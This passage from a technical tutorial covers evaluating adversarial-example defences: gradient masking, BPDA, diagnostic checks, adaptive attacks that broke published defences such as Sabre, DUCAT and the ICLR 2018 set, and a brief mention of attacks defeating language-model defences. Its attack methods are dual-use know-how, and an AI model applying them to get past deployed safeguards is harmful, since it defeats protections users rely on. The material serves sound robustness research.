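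The DOI averages over budgets, giving equal weight to every ε up to the point where the defence frontier reaches zero. Two defences can have the same score when one is better against small changes and the other against large ones. An evaluator with a particular threat model should look at the part of the curve that matches it. The score also depends on which other models are in the comparison, so Scionis and colleagues have published a fixed reference set.

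The attack frontier similarly depends on the attacks in the pool. An AOI of 99% means that an ensemble did almost as well as all seven attacks with their restarts and target classes, not that it came within 1% of the true worst case. If every attack in the pool misses the same adversarial example, so does the frontier. This is a real possibility because all seven attacks follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients or contain non-differentiable parts, and suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool.

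## Recognising an attack that failed for the wrong reason

Gradient masking is one of the most common reasons why attacks fail against defences that are not robust. The defence's gradients are useless to the attacker, which makes the defence harder to test, but adversarial examples still exist and the defence is not much harder to fool.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three forms of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation without a useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices, and each gradient reflects only one draw (the remedy is to average over many draws). Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that repeatedly passes the image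 through a network to clean it. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, multiplies the derivatives of all the stages together. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, only about 10⁻³⁰ of it reaches the pixels. If each stage instead increases it by half, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷.

### A defence that rounds pixel values

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels (0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1) and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. If g is the rounding function, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss L for pixel value xᵢ as

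∂L/∂xᵢ = g′(xᵢ) · ∂L/∂g(xᵢ).

Because g is a step function, its derivative g′ is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The product of g′ and the classifier's gradient is therefore zero wherever it is defined, however sensitive the classifier is. PGD never moves from its starting point, and the evaluator records a robust accuracy about equal to the clean accuracy.

Yet the rounding gives almost no protection. The levels are 0.143 apart, and the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or 0.031. A value that the attacker raises by this amount will jump to the next level if it starts less than 0.031 below the midpoint between two levels. If values are evenly spread, about 22% of them will jump, each by the full 0.143. The average rise is therefore 0.22 × 0.143, or 0.031, the same as without rounding.

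Athalye and colleagues' remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It changes one PGD step as follows:

1. Round the image and run the classifier on it, exactly as the defence would.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded image.
3. Use that gradient as if it belonged to the unrounded image. This amounts to replacing the staircase with the straight line g(x) = x, but only in the backward pass.
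4. Move the unrounded image and project it back into the budget as usual.

A straight line can stand in for rounding because rounding changes an image only slightly. Each step of the attack is a little inaccurate, so it may need more steps. For other operations, the attacker needs a different smooth function that stays close to the original. When Athalye and colleagues also used the stand-in in the forward pass, the attack was useless against one defence and many times less effective against another. An attack counts as a success only if the complete defence, including any rounding, mislabels the final image.

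*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes a nearly identical case in Sabre, a defence accepted at a leading security conference. One release of its code rounded inputs to eight levels, so PGD made no progress and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 appeared to be 90%. When Carlini switched the rounding off during the attack and back on for the final test, accuracy fell to 0%. This worked because the levels were fine enough for the attack to ignore the rounding.

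BPDA can itself cause gradient masking, as it did in an earlier release of Sabre. The developers had applied it to a step that was already differentiable, which replaced a good gradient with a much worse one. Removing BPDA from that step reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack to 0% at 8/255.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose robustness to white-box attacks was claimed but not proved. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, within each paper's own threat model.

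| Paper | Method | Masking | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman et al. | Encodes each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Ma et al. | Detects adversarial images by their distance to neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Guo et al. | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Dhillon et al. | Switches off random parts of the network | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
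| Xie et al. | Resizes and pads the image at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Song et al. | Cleans the image with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Samangouei et al. | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Madry et al. | Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Na et al. | Adversarial training in stages | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

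The budgets differ, so each figure is best compared with the result in its own paper. Guo et al. had reported over 60% for their strongest versions, Song et al. 46% and Xie et al. 32.8%. Xie et al. had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Dhillon et al. had tested only a single gradient step.

Buckman et al. also combined their encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

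### Five signs of masking

Doubling the number of PGD steps is an easy first check. If the success rate rises, the attack had not converged and the reported robust accuracy is too high. If the rate stays the same, the attack has either converged or got stuck, and this check cannot distinguish the two. Against the rounding defence, the rate would not change at all. Comparing PGD with the one-step FGSM is more informative, because many steps should do at least as well as one. In Sabre's published results, PGD did worse than FGSM. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the expected pattern for a new defence, with accuracy falling as PGD goes from 1 to 200 steps. This shows that the gradient is not zero everywhere, but it could still be noisy or misleading.

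Running an attack with a very large budget tests whether it can succeed at all. No classifier can beat guessing at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, and with no limit every attack should reach 100% success. Sabre's reported accuracy at 0.5 was about 92.66%, which is impossible. A shortfall proves that the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist, but it doesn't show how wrong the accuracy reported at 8/255 is. Full success is only weak evidence that the attack works at small budgets, since it may find large changes easily and still miss small ones.

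Attacks that don't use gradients should not beat attacks that do, because a white-box attacker has strictly more information. If Square Attack, which uses no gradients, breaks many images that the gradient-based attack PGD cannot, the model's gradients are probably masked, meaning they fail to guide PGD to a successful attack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found masking this way in TRADES, a standard form of adversarial training that balances the losses on clean and attacked images. Some training runs had masked gradients and others with identical settings did not, so an evaluator has to repeat the check on every trained copy.

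Adversarial examples made on a different model can reveal the same problem. In Buckman et al.'s own tests, such examples reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

The comparison is less informative when the gradient-free attack does no better than the gradient-based one. Gradient-free attacks can need over 100,000 queries, and they work poorly against randomised defences. *DIGN* (2026), which proposes a noise-based defence, reports 75.81% robust accuracy under a form of BPDA and 75.69% under Square Attack with averaged predictions. The agreement is encouraging, but the BPDA attack took only 20 steps from a single starting point, and both attacks may have stopped too early.

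Random search is the crudest check. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If this finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, PGD is not working properly. The evaluator learns little from a search that finds nothing, because the effects of random changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out.

The evaluator can also inspect the gradient directly. If it is exactly zero, PGD had no direction to follow, so its failure on that image is no evidence of robustness. The defence may not be the cause. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary networks to tell marked from unmarked bubbles on ballot papers. For one of them, an undefended ResNet-20, the gradient at PGD's first step was zero on all 1,000 bubbles tested. Its predictions were so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy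 loss was rounded to zero by the computer's limited precision. They solved the problem by adapting the DLR loss to two classes.

A non-zero gradient can be as useless to an attack as a zero gradient. Another Sabre release used a supposedly differentiable form of rounding whose slope was negative almost everywhere, so the gradient pointed away from adversarial examples.

These checks can also support a defence's claim to robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One showed classic gradient masking and lost its apparent robustness under adaptive attacks. Another, which produced more realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy, and PGD with the true gradients was the strongest attack on it, or nearly so. At a budget of 16/255, however, a BPDA attack sometimes did better, which suggests that the defence's gradients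 became less reliable there.

### Planting an example that the attack must find

These signs reveal a failed attack only if something looks odd. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a more active test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They change the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it.

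The test keeps every layer of the network except the last. For each test image, the evaluator draws random points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly on its edge, and passes them all through the remaining layers. The evaluator then trains a new final layer to put the inner points, including the original image, in class 0 and the edge points in class 1. If this layer separates the two groups perfectly, every edge point is an adversarial example. The evaluator then runs the original attack on this two-class network. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds any point in class 1, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass.

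The score means little if the planted examples are too easy to find. The evaluator therefore also tries about as many random points as the attack makes queries, and the attack should succeed much more often than this random search. The test gets harder with more inner points and easier with more edge points. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack doesn't reach that rate at any setting, or if random search does about as well, the attack has failed the test.

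The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed Zimmermann and colleagues' test. The lowest score they describe was 0.04, for the evaluation of a defence by Sarkar et al. The evaluation code had let the network's normalisation settings change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and increased the PGD steps from 20 to 75, which raised the score to 1.0 and reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

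Detectors need two versions of the test, one in which the planted examples must escape detection and one in which they must trigger it. With only one version, an attack could pass while ignoring the detector. The original attack on a detector by Yang et al. scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

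Both of the evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, by Sen et al., the attack worked, but the evaluators had set it to move images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected labels that the network had already got wrong. The test can't catch this error because its two-class network always labels the original image correctly. In the other, by Zhang and Wang, the test was too easy, and random points succeeded more than 75% of the time.

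Stronger attacks eventually broke all 13 defences, so the result measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, not how common bad evaluations are. An attack that fails the test can still break a defence. Four of the stronger attacks also scored below 0.95, which suggests that even better attacks exist.

### Finding out what went wrong

A failed test does not tell the evaluator what to repair. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, link six measurable symptoms to likely repairs:

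- The gradient is zero or cannot be computed. Use BPDA.
- The loss changes by 10% or more when the image moves by a tiny random amount. Average the loss over many such movements.
- The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later image that was not adversarial. Keep the best image found.
- The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps. Use more steps or change their size.
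- The attack fooled a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself. Include the missing parts in the attack.
- The attack fails even with an unlimited budget. Change the loss.

The third symptom was a bug in the PGD code of all four of the most used attack libraries at the time (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks).

Pintor and colleagues tested the repairs on seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR models and 0.5 for MNIST models.

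| Defence | Main problems | Robust accuracy before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao et al.) | Noisy loss, discarded successes, unfinished search | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations (Guo et al.) | Noisy loss, discarded successes, unfinished search | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
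| Detector by Yu et al. | Unfinished search, very small gradients | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished search, stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

The 9% for Xiao et al.'s network is close to the 7.40% now on RobustBench, and about half the 18.50% that AutoAttack found. Switching to the DLR loss does not always improve an attack. APGD with DLR also left deep neural rejection at 20%, whereas cross-entropy reduced it to 2%. That network tends to give all classes nearly equal scores on unusual images, which makes the denominator of the DLR loss tiny.

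None of the six indicators fired for an undefended network or an adversarially trained one under 100-step PGD. But the unlimited-budget check fired for six other published defences. Five were from RobustBench, and APGD failed on two to five of the ten images tried for each of them. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong for the RobustBench models, because an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still work well at 8/255, and later attacks have rarely lowered the AutoAttack figures for adversarially trained networks by more than a percentage point. The sixth defence, by Stutz et al., is more suspicious, because APGD failed on all ten images and left its robust accuracy at 90%.

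Software can now do some of this screening. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that 92% of the configurations one such tool flagged did have masked gradients. That figure does not account for any masking the tool missed, which would matter more to an evaluator.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) passed several of the usual checks but still had masked gradients. The paper reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. The network receives noisy copies of the image at four resolutions. Classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each make a prediction, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. CrossMax subtracts each classifier's highest score from all its scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across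 classifiers from all the scores for that class. The final score for each class is the median or a value near the top, such as the third highest, so that badly wrong scores from one layer cannot decide the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued that the robustness was real. When they altered an image until the network assigned it to a chosen class, with no tight limit on the size of the change, the image came to look like that class to a person. Robust networks often behave this way, and the result showed that gradients could guide large changes.

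Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and found two warning signs. A plot of the loss around an image was full of sharp spikes, which largely disappeared when they fixed the random choices. In Zimmermann and colleagues' test, the original evaluation found the planted example only 60% of the time. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues then built a stronger attack in stages, measuring accuracy on 100 images.

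| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, but run on a copy that averages the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also tuning the steps, draws and loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

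Bypassing CrossMax caused the largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. If CrossMax had provided real robustness, most examples made without it should have failed against the full defence. With 100 images, the sampling error on the final figures is about three percentage points, far too small to explain the gap from the original claim. The attacks did produce image changes that looked meaningful to humans, but these were poor evidence of robustness to small changes.

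The first version of the re-evaluation, which reported accuracy near zero, also had a serious error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so changes could reach 160/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the bug, and the table gives the corrected results.

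Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence that combines 54 layers. He argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the defence, because people saw the same wrong class as the model. His evidence was two images, which a lecture audience classified from a short list of options. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own adversarial changes were interpretable in this way.

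To prevent similar mistakes, Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial images to disk and evaluate them with a separate program that uses the original data and the unmodified defence. This program can measure how much each image differs from the original, so an error in the attack code cannot enlarge the perturbation budget unnoticed.

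## Designing an attack for a particular defence

An adaptive attack is an attack the evaluator designs for a particular defence, using full knowledge of how the finished defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares it to the final run of a model on held-out test data. If the developers change the defence afterwards, they need a new attack that accounts for the change.

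Including an adaptive attack in a paper does not guarantee a good evaluation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the papers included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third of defences in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13, using only known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Twelve of the 13 development teams replied when told of the results, and all twelve confirmed them.

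### The procedure

Tramèr and colleagues describe how they arrived at each attack, including the attempts that failed. Their working method amounts to seven steps:

1. Read the paper, then the code. Hu et al.'s paper never defined its version of PGD, and only the code showed that it left out the sign function. Its steps were therefore tiny whenever the network was confident.
2. State what must be true of an image for it to defeat the defence. Against a plain classifier, one wrong class must have a higher logit than the right one. If the defence can reject images, the image must also avoid rejection.
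3. Find the component that the defence relies on. Li et al.'s classifier used three networks and four terms to score each class, but only one term differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5%.
4. Write a loss whose highest value is always a successful attack.
5. Include the whole defence in the gradient calculation, and replace any part without a useful derivative (by BPDA, for example). Bafna et al.'s defence compresses each image before classifying it. All of its operations were differentiable, so it only had to be rewritten in software that computes gradients automatically.
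6. Run the attack until the loss levels off, and check for signs of gradient masking.
7. If the attack fails, find out why before adding anything to it.

Each attack began as plain gradient descent and became more complex only when the simpler version failed. Every final attack was simpler than the one in the original paper. Simple attacks have fewer places for errors, and when they fail, the cause is easier to find.

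These steps are not strict rules. Sen et al.'s defence takes a majority vote of three networks, so an attacker has to fool only two of them. Tramèr and colleagues first tried a loss that averaged all three networks' probabilities, although they knew it did not match the vote. This attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 1.5%, so they never wrote a better loss.

### The thirteen defences

The table compares the results of earlier attacks with those of the new ones. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or 0.031.

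| Defence | Method | Earlier result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao et al. | Keeps only the strongest activations, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Roth et al. | Rejects images whose scores shift under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | None detected |
| Li et al. | Classifies with a generative model | Above 0% even at 25/255 | 0% |
| Bafna et al. | Compresses the image (MNIST, ℓ0) | Over 75% with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 pixels needed (undefended: 15) |
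| Pang et al., 2020 | Trains with a different loss | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Verma and Swami | Combines networks through an error-correcting code | 57% | Under 5% |
| Pang et al., 2019 | Trains several networks to differ (budget 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% |
| Sen et al. | Takes a vote of networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Yang, Li et al. | Checks a speech transcript against that of the recording's opening | Unlimited attack often failed | Median change of 46 needed (undefended: 41) |
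| Pang, Xu and Zhu | Averages predictions over blends with other images | About 57% | 43.9% |
| Yang, Zhang et al. | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Yin et al. | Uses one adversarially trained detector per class | 55% | 37% |
| Hu et al. | Rejects images by their response to noise and to attack steps | Attack success of 8.5% or 32% at 0.1, depending on the loss | 0%, none detected |

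Three of the defences kept more than 30% accuracy, but most of that comes from adversarial training. Pang, Xu and Zhu's method raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network only from 42.5% to 43.9%. Yang, Zhang et al.'s defence scored 32%, while the same network reaches 40% or more with adversarial training alone. Yin et al.'s scored 37%, which is also below ordinary adversarial training.

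A defence can make adversarial training worse by weakening the attack that generates the training examples, as Buckman et al.'s encoding did. A claim that a defence "also works with adversarial training" therefore needs a comparison with adversarial training alone.

### From claimed to measured accuracy

Verma and Swami trained a set of networks that each output one bit, and assigned each image to the class whose bit sequence was closest to the networks' outputs. They reported 57% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. No classifier can beat guessing at 0.5, so the attack was clearly failing.

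The cause was in the code, which squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied softmax and then took another logarithm to compute the loss. Very small values can round to zero after the squeezing, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes with five restarts each and kept any success along the way, bringing accuracy below 5%.

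Attacking Pang et al.'s 2019 ensemble did not require a new loss function. Pang et al. had tested it with ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, which is barely enough to reach the edge of the allowed region. They also reported higher accuracy than a leading adversarially trained model, which was suspicious because the ensemble does not use adversarial training. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps and 7% with three repeats. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original, cut accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a few repeats.

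Yin et al.'s defence is a harder case, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. Each of its detectors scores how well the image fits one class. The highest score decides the label, and the defence rejects the image if that score is too low. The developers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, which sounds sensible. But suppose the scores are 4 for "cat", the right class, and 3 for "dog", and the attack can reach either of two images:

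| | Cat | Dog | Developers' loss | Dog minus cat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 6 | 5 | 5 | −1 | Cat |
| Image B | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | Dog |

The developers' loss is higher for image A, which the model still labels "cat", so even a perfect optimiser would return a failed attack, and running the attack for longer does not help. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent.

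They instead targeted each wrong class in turn, maximising the difference between its score and the highest other score. Once the target class led, the attack kept raising that class's score to avoid rejection. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the defence set to reject 5% of clean images. Doubling the steps from 100 to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so a much lower figure is unlikely, though possible.

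### Why extra loss terms weaken an attack

An obvious way to attack a defence that makes several checks is to write one loss term per check and add them up. Hu et al.'s own adaptive attack had four terms: one for fooling the classifier, one for staying stable under noise, and two for staying within a few gradient steps of another label.

A sum of margins can be high even when one of the conditions fails. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the margin a by which an image fools a classifier and the margin b by which it fools a detector are both positive. An image with a = 5 and b = −1 has a sum of 4, while one with a = 1 and b = 1 has a sum of 2. Maximising the sum therefore selects the first image, which the detector catches. Maximising the smaller of the two margins, which is −1 for the first image and 1 for the second, would select the second image instead.

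The terms can also differ greatly in scale. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the length of the cross-entropy gradient can be 10⁻⁵ or less when the network is confident and close to 1 when two classes are nearly tied. A second term with a steady gradient of about 0.01 would mostly determine the search direction in the first case and have almost no effect in the second, so no fixed weighting suits both. Even well-balanced terms may push the same pixel in opposite directions, and the perturbation budget limits how far that pixel can move.

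Tramèr and colleagues replaced Hu et al.'s four-term loss with a one-dimensional search. They used ordinary PGD to make an adversarial example that the network classified with high confidence, then ran a binary search along the straight line between it and the original image. Images close to the original are unstable under noise and those close to the adversarial example are too far from any other label, but the search usually finds a point in between that passes both checks.

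Extra loss terms can work when they do not conflict. For the speech defence, Tramèr and colleagues summed two equally weighted losses, one for the full transcript and one for the opening of the recording. Both used the same fixed target phrase. If the second loss had instead used the current full transcript as its target, the two would have conflicted for much of the search.

### Defences with dummy classes

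Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, suggested that this happens because the network has to put clean and attacked images in the same class. Their method, DUCAT, adds a dummy class for every real one, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs, including "cat" and "dummy cat". For the last 25 of 130 passes through the training data, a clean cat image is labelled 75% "cat" and 25% "dummy cat", and an attacked cat image is labelled 100% "dummy cat". After training, the defence converts any dummy class the network predicts to the matching real class, such as "dummy cat" to "cat".

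On a ResNet-18, DUCAT raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. Improving both by this much at once would have been a major advance.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, March 2026) showed that DUCAT's apparent gain in robustness was not real. Given an image of a cat, an ordinary attack tries to make any output other than "cat" the highest, and DUCAT's training has made "dummy cat" the easiest one to reach. AutoAttack alters the image until "dummy cat" is the highest output, records a success and moves on to other images. The defence then converts "dummy cat" back to "cat", so the image counts as correctly classified.

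In symbols, let z be the outputs, y the true class, K the number of real classes and y + K the dummy of y. An ordinary attack aims for

z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ < 0.

But the final label is wrong only if some other output exceeds both "cat" and "dummy cat":

max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max over i ∉ {y, y+K} of zᵢ < 0.

Two possible results of an attack show the difference. The attacker wants each margin to be as low as possible.

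| | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog | Ordinary margin | Correct margin | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 2 | 6 | 3 | −4 | 3 | Cat |
| Image B | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | −1 | −0.5 | Dog |

Image A is the better attack as measured by the ordinary margin, but only image B defeats the defence. Yin et al.'s evaluation has the same kind of inconsistency.

The correct margin depends on whichever of z_y and z_{y+K} is larger. A loss that attacked only the larger one would keep switching between them, since pushing one down can leave the other on top. Yu and colleagues therefore attack both, with a weight that shifts smoothly towards the larger:

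L = α · CE(z/s, y) + (1 − α) · CE(z/s, y+K), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(z_y − z_{y+K}))).

CE is the cross-entropy loss, and c sets how sharply the weight shifts. The attack divides the outputs by s, the gap between the two highest, which keeps cross-entropy from saturating. It treats α and s as constants when it computes the gradient.

The gradient of L is a weighted sum of the gradients of the outputs. If pᵢ is the softmax probability of output i after the division by s, the weights (leaving out a common factor of 1/s) are

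- p_y − α for the true class,
- p_{y+K} − (1 − α) for its dummy,
- pᵢ for every other output.

The weights of the true class and its dummy sum to minus the total probability of all the other outputs. The loss therefore always pushes the pair down as a whole and the other classes up, even if one member of the pair rises for a while.

Suppose the attack has already pushed an image into the dummy class, and the model outputs 2 for "cat", 4 for "dummy cat", 3 for "dog" and far lower values for all other classes. Then s is 1 and the probabilities are 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. With c = 2, close to the best value Yu and colleagues found for this defence, α is 0.018.

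| Weight in the gradient | Cat | Dummy cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | −0.910 | +0.665 | +0.245 |
| New loss | +0.072 | −0.317 | +0.245 |

Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the image further into the dummy class, while the new loss pushes it out towards "dog".

Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of an untargeted attack with this loss, and a 1,000-step version that also targeted particular classes. They tested DUCAT with three kinds of adversarial training: standard, MART (which treats misclassified images separately) and consistency training (which trains the model to make similar predictions on differently altered copies of an image). The table adds Wang and colleagues' results for the same training without dummy classes. All figures are robust accuracy at 8/255.

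| Dataset and training | No dummies, AutoAttack | Dummies, AutoAttack | Dummies, 100 steps | Dummies, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 25.02% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
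| CIFAR-100, consistency | 25.39% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

In all six cases, the dummy classes made the network 7 to 17 percentage points less robust than the same training without them. With standard training on CIFAR-10, DUCAT gained 6 points of clean accuracy but lost 17 points of robust accuracy, so the trade-off it was meant to remove remains.

The exact figures are less certain than the conclusion. A chart in Yu and colleagues' paper gives 35.60% and 26.42% for the standard CIFAR-10 defence, but their table gives 32.01% and 29.52%. The table also repeats Wang and colleagues' AutoAttack results. A simpler test would merge each pair of outputs by taking the larger, which leaves every final label unchanged, and run AutoAttack on the ten merged outputs. Yu and colleagues do not report such a run, so it is unclear how much of the drop required a new loss and how much required only attacking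 the complete defence.

Wang and colleagues considered whether an attacker could get around the dummy classes, and argued that a white-box attacker knows the network but not which dummy belongs to which class, because the conversion happens outside the network and the developer could shuffle the order. Relying on this secret breaks Kerckhoffs' principle, and the secret would be hard to keep anyway, because training puts a quarter of each clean label on the matching dummy. An attacker could probably find the pairs by averaging the network's outputs over a few clean images of each class.

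A targeted attack left 70.23% accuracy, compared with 65.10% for the untargeted version. But the targeted attack took only ten steps towards one randomly chosen class, instead of trying several classes for each image.

Yu and colleagues' test results also contained a warning sign. The standard CIFAR-10 defence kept 62.71% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 73.03% under an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, but Tramèr and colleagues note that these two losses typically give results within a few points of each other. An attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss tries to raise only the highest wrong output, which here is usually the dummy, so the defence misdirected it more than PGD.

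### Fixed tests and hand-built attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand and that no automated tool can evaluate every defence thoroughly, because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had already been run on four of the 13 defences they studied, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defences that reject images.

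The argument for a fixed test is that it makes defences easier to compare. The result of a hand-built attack depends on the attacker's skill and effort as well as on the defence, so it is hard to rank two defences that different people attacked. Croce and colleagues point out that an earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outside evaluations and received too few to stay up to date.

RobustBench makes its fixed test more reliable by restricting which classifiers it accepts. A classifier must have generally non-zero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Croce and colleagues concede that these restrictions may bias the leaderboard, and would lift them if reliable standard tests for the excluded defences appeared. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) gives some support for excluding optimisation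 loops. It examined nine defences that run one on each image and found that all nine were significantly less robust than reported.

The three restrictions are not enough. DUCAT has usable gradients, no randomness and no loop, yet its AutoAttack result was 29 points too high. However, RobustBench also requires one output per class, so a DUCAT entry would have had to merge each class's output with that of its dummy class, which might have exposed the problem.

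In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) tried to automate part of the expert's work. Their tool builds attacks by combining attack algorithms and their settings, loss functions, and changes to the network, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA. It first finds the change that makes the network easiest to attack. It then tries many combinations of algorithm and loss on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats until one attack is left. The next round looks for an attack that works on the images where this one failed.

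On ten of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or slightly better. This weakens the claim that adaptation cannot be automated, since much of what experts do is try known parts in new combinations. But the tool can only combine parts that someone has supplied. Yao and colleagues accept that people still had to invent new kinds of attack, although they wrote before AI agents could write attack code.

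*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks also defeated 12 defences of language models, with success rates above 90% for most, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a continuing cycle for image models, in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them.

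### Reporting both results

An evaluation should report results from both a fixed test and an adaptive attack. The AutoAttack figure allows comparison with other defences under identical conditions, while the adaptive figure is better evidence of what the defence withstands. Tramèr and colleagues would put only adaptive results in the main text and the rest in an appendix. RobustBench treats the two as complementary and invites adaptive evaluations of its entries.

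A useful format is one row per defence, with the undefended baseline or the training method it builds on beside it. For DUCAT with standard training on CIFAR-10, the rows would be:

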